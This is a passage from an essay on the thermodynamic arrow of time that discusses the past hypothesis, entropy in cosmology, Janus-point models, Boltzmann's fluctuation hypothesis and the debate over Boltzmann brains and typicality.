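- A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, and so to the square of its mass. One of a million solar masses has about 10⁸⁹, and the roughly 10¹⁰ such black holes in the centres of galaxies have 10⁹⁹ between them.
- The observable universe has a mass of about 10²² suns. A single black hole of that mass would have an entropy of about 10¹²¹.

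Entropy is the logarithm of phase-space volume, so the first macrostate occupies a fraction of about e^(−10¹²¹) of the available phase space. Subtracting 10⁸⁸ or 10⁹⁹ from 10¹²¹ does not visibly change the exponent. Penrose's figure was one part in 10^(10¹²³), and a mass ten times larger would account for the difference. The precise exponent hardly matters, but the calculation assumes that the horizon's area reflects the number of microstates and that the total phase space is finite.

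### Does the early universe have an entropy?

The philosopher of physics John Earman argued in 2006 that such numbers are meaningless, and called the past hypothesis "not even false". Frigg reports that Earman examined a simple model of an expanding universe in general relativity and found that its probabilities are typically ill-defined or meaningless. Earman argued that more realistic models would have the same problem. He also argued that even if a future theory of quantum gravity gave the early universe a definite entropy, the dynamics of these models would not guarantee that the entropy then rises steadily.

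Lazarovici and Reichert reply to a Newtonian version of the worry. The phase-space volume of point masses in a container is infinite, because two masses can come arbitrarily close and so reach unlimited speeds. They attribute this to the choice of macrostates, and argue that a macrostate should also specify the total potential energy. This limits how close any two masses can be and makes the volume finite.

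That is a good answer for Newtonian gravity, but Earman's objection was about general relativity, where the difficulty remains. Published estimates of the probability of inflation, a proposed burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe, differ by up to 85 orders of magnitude because they use different measures (Gryb and Friederich 2025, *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus*). Carroll and Chen rely on entropy throughout but admit that nobody reliably understands it in quantum gravity. Earman's objection therefore undermines Penrose's number more than it undermines the claim, based on observation, that the early universe was smooth and far from equilibrium. But Albert's theory needs a measure over the first macrostate, and nobody has yet written one down for the actual universe.

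### Does a beginning need explaining?

The philosophers Huw Price and Craig Callender took opposite sides on whether the universe's low initial entropy needs explaining, in a 2004 volume of debates. Price holds that the whole asymmetry of thermodynamics comes from one fact, the low entropy at one end of time. In *The Thermodynamic Arrow* he argues that adding a time-asymmetric mechanism to push entropy up leaves two asymmetries to explain where one would do. The remaining puzzle is why the early universe was so smooth, and Price admits that it isn't yet clear what a solution would look like. He also asks us to treat both ends of time alike, so that any state we consider natural at the beginning should seem equally natural at the end.

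Callender answers that there is no puzzle. He argues that no single feature of a fact, such as being improbable, makes it require an explanation, and that the imaginable explanations for the low-entropy start are not much more satisfying than accepting it as a basic fact. Boltzmann came to a similar position in 1897.

Callender is right about the improbability, because a small phase-space volume makes a state improbable only if something selects states in proportion to volume, and we have no reason to think anything selected the first state of the universe that way. Searching for an explanation may still be worthwhile. Carroll and Chen observe that the excess of matter over antimatter could equally be accepted as a basic fact, yet physicists look for a process that produced it. We can explain the beginning only if we can find a theory that yields it and assumes less.

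### Universes without equilibrium

Several physicists have tried to build such a theory by giving up the premise that phase space is bounded. Zermelo had defended that premise for a gas in a vessel. Boltzmann replied in 1896 by questioning whether the universe's available space and total energy are finite. If they are not, phase space can hold infinitely many non-overlapping regions of equal volume, and Poincaré's proof fails. There also need not be a macrostate of highest entropy, and entropy can rise from any starting point.

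Goldstein and colleagues analyse a simple case devised by the physicist Sean Carroll, a gas of N particles that fly freely through infinite space without colliding. Let y be the average squared distance of the particles from their common centre. Then

y(t) = (2E/N)(t − τ)² + α,

where E is the energy and α and τ are constants. If y alone defines the macrostate, the entropy is (3N − 5)/2 · k log y plus a constant. It has a single minimum, at time τ, and rises without limit on both sides. Creatures on either side would call the direction of τ their past. No special first state is needed, because every history has this shape. The result does depend on describing the gas by its size alone. With the macrostates of ordinary kinetic theory, as Goldstein and colleagues note, the entropy of this gas would never change.

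The problem about the past also returns, because most microstates by volume with a given present size are very near their minimum, which would again make the apparent past an illusion. But a moment picked at random from a long stretch of any one history almost certainly lies far from the minimum. Both answers are possible because the total volume is infinite, so the result depends on how one restricts it to a finite volume. Goldstein and colleagues use evidence to choose between them. Dinosaur bones support a past with dinosaurs, and we don't need a theory of microstates first to infer this. Lazarovici and Reichert argue that if nearly all histories have an arrow of time, we should look for the past that would make the present typical. Both arguments are reasonable, but they add a rule of inference that doesn't follow from the infinite volume.

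Carroll and Chen apply the idea to cosmology. In their model, a generic universe spreads out until it is nearly empty, and a small vacuum energy keeps it expanding. Very rarely, a quantum fluctuation lifts a field high enough to start inflation in a small patch. They estimate the probability of this at about 10^(−10^(10⁵⁶)) for each region of the relevant size and duration. The patch grows into new universes that start with low entropy, while the total entropy keeps rising. The same happens in the opposite direction of time, so the model as a whole has no arrow of time.

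Carroll and Chen have to assume a positive vacuum energy, a field that can drive inflation, and an infinite number of physical variables, nearly all of which must settle into their lowest states before inflation begins. The empty phase must also decay more slowly than it expands. They calculated the fluctuation against a fixed background and assumed that space would inflate in response, which only a quantum theory of gravity could confirm. They list several of these points as open.

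Barbour, Koslowski and Mercati (2014), in *Identification of a gravitational arrow of time*, rely on much less speculative physics. They consider N point masses under Newtonian gravity, with zero total energy and zero angular momentum. By a result of Lagrange and Jacobi, the second time derivative of the system's moment of inertia, a measure of its overall size, equals twice the magnitude of its potential energy. Since this is always positive, the size has a single minimum, which they later called the Janus point after the two-faced Roman god. They also defined "complexity" as the system's overall size divided by an average distance between particles that gives the most weight to the closest pairs. In a simulation of 1,000 particles, complexity was lowest near the Janus point, where the particles were spread most evenly, and grew in both directions of time as they gathered into clusters.

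Complexity is not entropy, and Barbour and colleagues do not claim to explain every arrow of time. In *Comment on the "Janus Point" Explanation of the Arrow of Time*, Zeh (2016) calls the result trivial, since any group of unbound objects flies apart in both directions of time. He adds that a realistic version would need a further improbable condition, that there be almost no radiation at the Janus point. This second objection is more damaging, because the condition would be a past hypothesis placed in the middle of time. The model must also carry over from Newton's theory to general relativity, which Barbour and colleagues make plausible but do not prove.

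### Removing the size of the universe

The most recent proposals question how to count states. Gryb (2025), in *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, starts from the claim that observations can reveal the universe's relative rate of expansion but not its overall size. Under Newtonian gravity, multiplying all distances by c², all momenta by 1/c and all times by c³ turns one possible history into another. For a planet, this makes a real difference, since we can compare its orbit with a ruler. But if everything is rescaled, including the ruler, Gryb argues that the two descriptions are of the same history. He concludes that the past hypothesis either relies on counting differences that are not real or loses the fixed measure needed to call the beginning special.

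Once the overall size of the system is removed from the description, the motion of the remaining variables no longer preserves phase-space volume. The equations gain a friction-like term, but they remain symmetric in time because the term's strength varies with the motion and changes sign when the motion is reversed. Liouville's theorem therefore fails, so the second condition of the recurrence theorem is not met. Histories can then settle towards stable end states in both directions of time, with a Janus point in between.

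Gryb and Friederich apply this to the smoothness of the early universe and to its rapid expansion. They consider the expansion at least as important, because most of the entropy that drives processes on Earth comes from nuclear fusion in the Sun. In the first minutes after the Big Bang, expansion cooled the universe too quickly for fusion to use up the hydrogen, which left fuel for the stars. In their model of a uniform universe, the expansion rate falls steadily towards a constant value, and the Big Bang is a Janus point. In a separate model of gravitating particles, states near the Janus point are smoother than later ones.

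To get these results, they must assume that size is unobservable for the universe as a whole, that the cosmological constant is positive, that matter meets a standard energy condition, and that the total energy of the particles is not negative. They must also choose a measure. Two measures in the literature make the distribution of particles uniform or nearly uniform at the Janus point, but Gryb and Friederich acknowledge that other measures generally put the Janus points elsewhere. They therefore face a milder form of the difficulty they raise against the past hypothesis, since the physics alone does not determine which measure is correct.

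## The view that we live in a fluctuation, and Boltzmann brains

Boltzmann also had a picture of the universe, the fluctuation hypothesis, that needs no special state at any time. He published it in *Questions of the Theory of Gases* (Boltzmann 1895), a year before Zermelo's objection. He was replying to the Irish mathematician Edward Culverwell, who had argued that if the H-theorem were true, the universe would already have dissipated all its energy. Boltzmann credited the idea to his old assistant, Dr Schuetz. On this hypothesis, the whole universe is in equilibrium and stays there for ever. Any one part of it is very unlikely to be far from equilibrium, but if the universe is large enough, a departure as great as the one around us probably exists somewhere. The H-curve then describes the universe, and its peaks correspond to the places where there is visible motion and life.

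Boltzmann's 1897 reply to Zermelo adds an account of the direction of time. In this account, the universe as a whole is in equilibrium, but here and there regions the size of our galaxy leave it for a few aeons. Relative to any fixed direction of time, entropy rises in as many of these "worlds" as it falls in. But their inhabitants call the direction of lower entropy "past" and the other "future", much as people everywhere on Earth call the direction of its centre "down". So they all find that entropy was low in the past, although the universe as a whole has no past or future, just as space has no up or down.

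The hypothesis is attractive because it needs no improbable beginning and no time-asymmetric law. The low entropy comes from recurrence, which Zermelo had used against the kinetic theory. Price values the hypothesis for explaining a local asymmetry in terms that are symmetric on a larger scale. Boltzmann anticipated the complaint that it is wasteful to posit so much dead universe to explain a small living part. He recalled a man who refused to believe that the Sun was 20 million German miles (about 150 million kilometres) away because he could not conceive of so much space with so little life in it. Still, Boltzmann presented the picture as speculation and called indulging in it a matter of taste.

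Physicists now call this kind of reasoning anthropic, because it takes into account that we can only find ourselves where observers can exist. Carroll, in *Boltzmann's Anthropic Brain*, compares it with the reason we live on a planet even though there is far more intergalactic space. Nothing happens in equilibrium, so no observers can exist there. This explains why we see some departure from equilibrium, but not why the departure is so large.

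### The smallest fluctuation that will do

The astronomer Arthur Eddington raised this difficulty in 1931. Small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones, so physicists in Boltzmann's universe should expect to find as much disorder as their own existence permits.

In the urn model with 100 balls, the left urn holds 80 balls about 5.4 × 10²⁰ times as often as it holds all 100. If life requires at least 80 balls on the left, then 76% of the moments when life is possible have exactly 80, and hardly any have more than 83. If the urn holds 80 balls now, the chance that it has held all 100 since it was last evenly split is about 3 in 10²¹, so an inhabitant who inferred such a past would almost certainly be wrong.

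Richard Feynman used the same reasoning to predict what we would find in places nobody has looked at yet, in a passage of his physics lectures that Carroll quotes in *Richard Feynman on Boltzmann Brains*. Suppose we examine 20 of the 100 balls and find them all on the left. If a fluctuation put them there, the other 80 should be split about evenly, because in the long run each ball's position is independent of the others. Feynman concluded that if the order in the world were a fluctuation, "we would not expect order anywhere but where we have just noticed ...". But astronomers keep finding stars and galaxies wherever they point a new telescope, so Feynman inferred that the order is left over from the universe's initial conditions.

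In *The Thermodynamical Arrow of Time*, Ćirković argues that the usual objections to Boltzmann's hypothesis are weaker than people assume, and defends a version in which our universe is one domain of a multiverse. But adding domains multiplies the small fluctuations along with the large ones. A multiverse helps only if its physics makes observers more common in large ordered regions than in small ones.

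Taken to its limit, Eddington's argument leads to a single brain, the smallest departure from equilibrium that contains an observer. The brain forms by chance, has a moment of experience with false memories, and dissolves. The cosmologists Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo named it the Boltzmann brain in 2004, although Boltzmann never proposed it.

The probability of a fluctuation depends on how far entropy must fall, not on how complicated the result is. Carroll gave this answer when the journalist George Musser suggested to him that a brain with a detailed picture of the universe might be as improbable as the universe itself. Separating two mixed gases, for example, is as simple to describe in a large box as in a small one, but entropy must fall much further in the large box.

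The possibility of Boltzmann brains also weakens Feynman's refutation. His test works for someone who really has looked through telescopes, but a Boltzmann brain could falsely remember doing so and finding order every time.

### Recurrence in an expanding universe

The fluctuation hypothesis might have attracted little further interest, since the evidence for a Big Bang 13.8 billion years ago suggests that the universe has an ordinary history. Dark energy brought recurrence back into cosmology. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and the simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If that energy is constant, matter thins out and the universe approaches de Sitter space, which expands exponentially for ever.

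In de Sitter space, every observer has a horizon, and light from beyond it never reaches them. For the measured amount of dark energy, the horizon is about 17 billion light-years away. Physicists assign it an entropy and a temperature, as they do for a black hole. The entropy is about 3 × 10¹²² in units of Boltzmann's constant k, and the temperature is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind argued in 2002 that the region inside the horizon therefore fluctuates and eventually recurs, like a sealed box of gas with a finite number of states.

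The timescales follow from these two numbers. At temperature T, the chance of finding an object of mass m is roughly e^(−mc²/kT).

- For one gram, the expected wait is about 10^(10⁶⁶) years.
- For a brain of about a kilogram, it is about 10^(10⁶⁹) years.
- For a return of everything inside the horizon, it is about e^(S/k), or 10^(10¹²²) years.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) quotes Carroll's condition for the problem to arise, which is that the universe lasts much longer than 10^(10⁶⁶) years and undergoes fluctuations that could create conscious observers. Using seconds instead of years makes no difference, because the conversion adds less than eight to the exponent, 10⁶⁶.

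A fluctuation back to a smooth Big Bang would have to remove almost all of the entropy of 10¹²², so brains are more common by a factor of about e^(10¹²²). An ordinary universe might form more easily if inflation started in a tiny patch, as in the model of Carroll and Jennifer Chen, but they estimate that this is still far less probable than a brain. Each new universe would have to contain enough ordinary observers to make up for this rarity. Carroll accepts that someone still has to show that most such universes would look like ours, rather than being much smaller and having a single galaxy.

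The analogy with a box of gas is uncertain. Nobody has proved that a finite horizon entropy means a finite number of states. Kimberly Boddy, Carroll and Jason Pollack argued in 2014 that the quantum state of de Sitter space settles down until nothing in it changes. Its "fluctuations" would then be the spread of results that a measuring device would find if one were present, so no brains would form.

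Dark energy may not be constant either. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that measures the history of cosmic expansion from the positions of millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has weakened. Combined with data on the cosmic background radiation and supernovae, its measurements favoured a changing dark energy over a constant one by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova sample. Physicists usually require five for a discovery. Even if the weakening is confirmed, we would not know whether Boltzmann brains will form, because dark energy could still level off at a positive value. And even if dark energy is constant today, the present vacuum might not last for 10^(10⁶⁶) years.

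### From counting brains to a conclusion

Getting from these timescales to a claim about ourselves takes several steps:

1. The universe lasts far longer than a brain needs to form by chance.
2. Fluctuations in that time really do produce brains, including some with exactly our memories and experiences.
3. These brains vastly outnumber the ordinary observers who have the same memories and experiences.
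4. We should reason as if we were a random member of the class of observers with those memories and experiences. This is the typicality assumption.
5. Therefore we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains.

Cosmologists usually assume that we are not Boltzmann brains, and therefore reject any theory on which such brains would outnumber ordinary observers. This argument is powerful because it excludes models that agree with every observation, but it is also suspect because it would let us conclude by reasoning alone that dark energy must eventually decay.

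The ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers is well defined in Boltzmann's universe, which has finitely many particles. But Carroll points out that in a de Sitter universe that expands forever, the numbers of both become infinite, and the ratio depends on how one counts.

James Hartle and Mark Srednicki rejected the typicality assumption in 2007. They imagined two theories that agree about human beings, one of which also predicts a vast population of intelligent creatures in the atmosphere of Jupiter. If we had to assume we were typical of all intelligent beings, we could reject the populous theory because we are human, without looking at Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki held that no physical process picked us at random from a class of observers. They judged a theory by the probability it gives that our data exist at all, and adding brains elsewhere doesn't reduce that probability.

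Their example is convincing against the assumption that we are typical of all intelligent beings, but their own rule has a drawback. Every possible set of data occurs somewhere in a universe that is large and old enough, so every theory of such a universe predicts our data with near certainty, and no observation can count against any of these theories. Their example also doesn't count against typicality within the narrower class in the fourth step. Humans can tell that they don't live on Jupiter, but a brain with exactly our experiences cannot tell that it isn't one of us. For this reason, Carroll (2017) holds in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that no choice of probabilities over observers removes the problem.

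Carroll's own solution is that theories dominated by Boltzmann brains are cognitively unstable, because "they cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". We believe in dark energy and statistical mechanics because of experiments that we remember or have read about. If we are probably brains with random memories, those experiments probably never took place, and we lose our reason for believing the theory that implied we were probably such brains. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold had already made this argument.

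This is a good reason not to accept the conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. A universe full of Boltzmann brains might exist even though nobody in it could have grounds for believing so. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, considers the new principle unnecessary. Most Boltzmann brains would have disordered experiences, so a theory in which they dominate gives a very low probability to experiences as orderly as ours, and ordinary Bayesian reasoning counts this against the theory. Page's method still requires a broad form of the typicality assumption, in which the probability of an observation is its share of all the observations that a theory predicts.

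Norton (2022), in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, illustrates how rare orderly experiences would be. We remember that the Sun rose on each of the past 365 days. A brain with random memories might remember a sunrise or no sunrise on each day, so there are 2³⁶⁵, or about 10¹¹⁰, possible combinations, and only one matches our memories. Norton calls brains with any of the other combinations "batty brains".

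Norton also doubts that the physics can produce such brains. The recurrence theorem may not apply to the universe, which could be infinite. Even if it does, only states that have already occurred would recur. A planet with people on it could come back, but not an isolated brain unless one had existed before. Reversing the laws of motion allows a decaying brain to reassemble itself, but Norton sees no guarantee that the process would then stop and turn into normal ageing.

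Norton's doubts about recurrence are well founded. His worry about turning points is weaker, because entropy normally rises in both directions of time from a low-entropy state, which makes such a state a turning point. He adds that the weak nuclear force is not symmetric in time. But reversing time still turns one possible history into another if we also swap matter with antimatter and left with right, so this asymmetry does little to prevent fluctuations.

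### A larger bubble

Someone who trusts their senses and memory can dismiss the Boltzmann brain without any of these arguments, but a fluctuation large enough to make those memories true is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen described one in 2021 and called it a "Boltzmann bubble". It contains the Earth and a few centuries of real history, during which people discovered the laws of physics in real laboratories. Before that there was only equilibrium, and the dinosaur bones formed by chance. The argument from cognitive instability does not rule out the bubble, because the evidence for the physics is genuine.

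Chen defines the bubble in his hypothesis as the smallest fluctuation that reproduces the entropy and the correlations we would expect from the past hypothesis, such as the match between a photograph and a face. Both hypotheses therefore fit our evidence equally well by construction. Preferring the past hypothesis requires giving it a higher prior probability, presumably because it is simpler, but Chen sees no clear difference in simplicity. Although the bubble's definition mentions the past hypothesis, describing one theory by reference to another does not by itself make it more complicated.

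In *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, Dogramaci argues that simplicity would not help even if it did favour the past hypothesis. Because the laws are symmetric in time, the mirror-image hypothesis, that entropy will be equally low equally far in the future, is just as simple. If simplicity makes the low-entropy past credible, it makes the low-entropy future credible too, and we should expect omelettes to turn back into eggs. Dogramaci grants that we have watched ice melt, and that a low-entropy past predicts this better than a low-entropy future does, but he notes that the two hypotheses are compatible. If we prefer the past hypothesis to a bubble because it assigns low entropy to more of history, we should prefer a low-entropy future for the same reason. He concludes, with some discomfort, that the least bad option is to suppose that the fundamental laws are not symmetric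 in time. Some versions of quantum mechanics, in which the wave function collapses at random, have such laws.

A defender of the past hypothesis has a better reply than Dogramaci allows. She can value having only one special condition, and need not value low entropy at as many times as possible. A universe with low entropy at both ends needs two such conditions, so it is less simple, and a universe with low entropy only in the future fits badly with the melting ice. This reply restores our ordinary expectations about the future, but it does not answer Chen's challenge, because the bubble also needs only one special condition.

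Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, explain why the rival hypotheses are hard to separate. They treat the entropy of the universe as a random process like the count in the urn. The odds of a change depend only on the present value and the time elapsed, and they are the same in both directions of time and in every era. Such a process does not determine which facts we should hold fixed when we calculate. If we fix only today's low entropy, entropy rises in both directions from now, and we are Boltzmann brains. If we fix only the low entropy of the Big Bang, we get the past hypothesis. If we fix only the entropy in the year 1000, the records of the last thousand years are reliable, but everything earlier is an illusion.

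Wolpert and colleagues maintain that we should fix every value we have good evidence for, and no others. We have evidence for today's entropy as well as for that of the Big Bang. If the entropy was a at the earlier time and is b now, the probability that it was c at some time in between is

P(c | a, b) = P(a | c) P(c | b) / P(a | b),

where each factor on the right depends only on the two values and the time between them.

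For example, if the urn held 100 balls 26 steps ago and holds 80 now, the count most likely fell throughout. But if it held 100 balls 200 steps ago, it most likely fell to about 60 and then climbed back to 80. Similarly, Wolpert and colleagues find that for some values the second law would have failed in our recent past, though it would still hold over longer periods and in the future.

On their account, we have reason to trust the past hypothesis more than the Boltzmann brain hypothesis only because we trust our observations of the early universe. They suggest that before astronomers had these observations, scientists should have considered the two equally likely. They also note that we trust records of any kind because we rely on the second law, so using records to support the second law is circular. To avoid this, we have to assume from the start that some records are reliable.

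The comparison between the hypotheses is illuminating, but it depends on the random process. Wolpert and colleagues say Boltzmann derived this process from Newton's laws, but he did not, because the H-theorem also needs the collision assumption. In a real gas, the future depends on the microstate, so two gases with the same entropy can develop differently. Treating the universe's entropy like the count in an urn is therefore a further hypothesis about the world and needs its own evidence.
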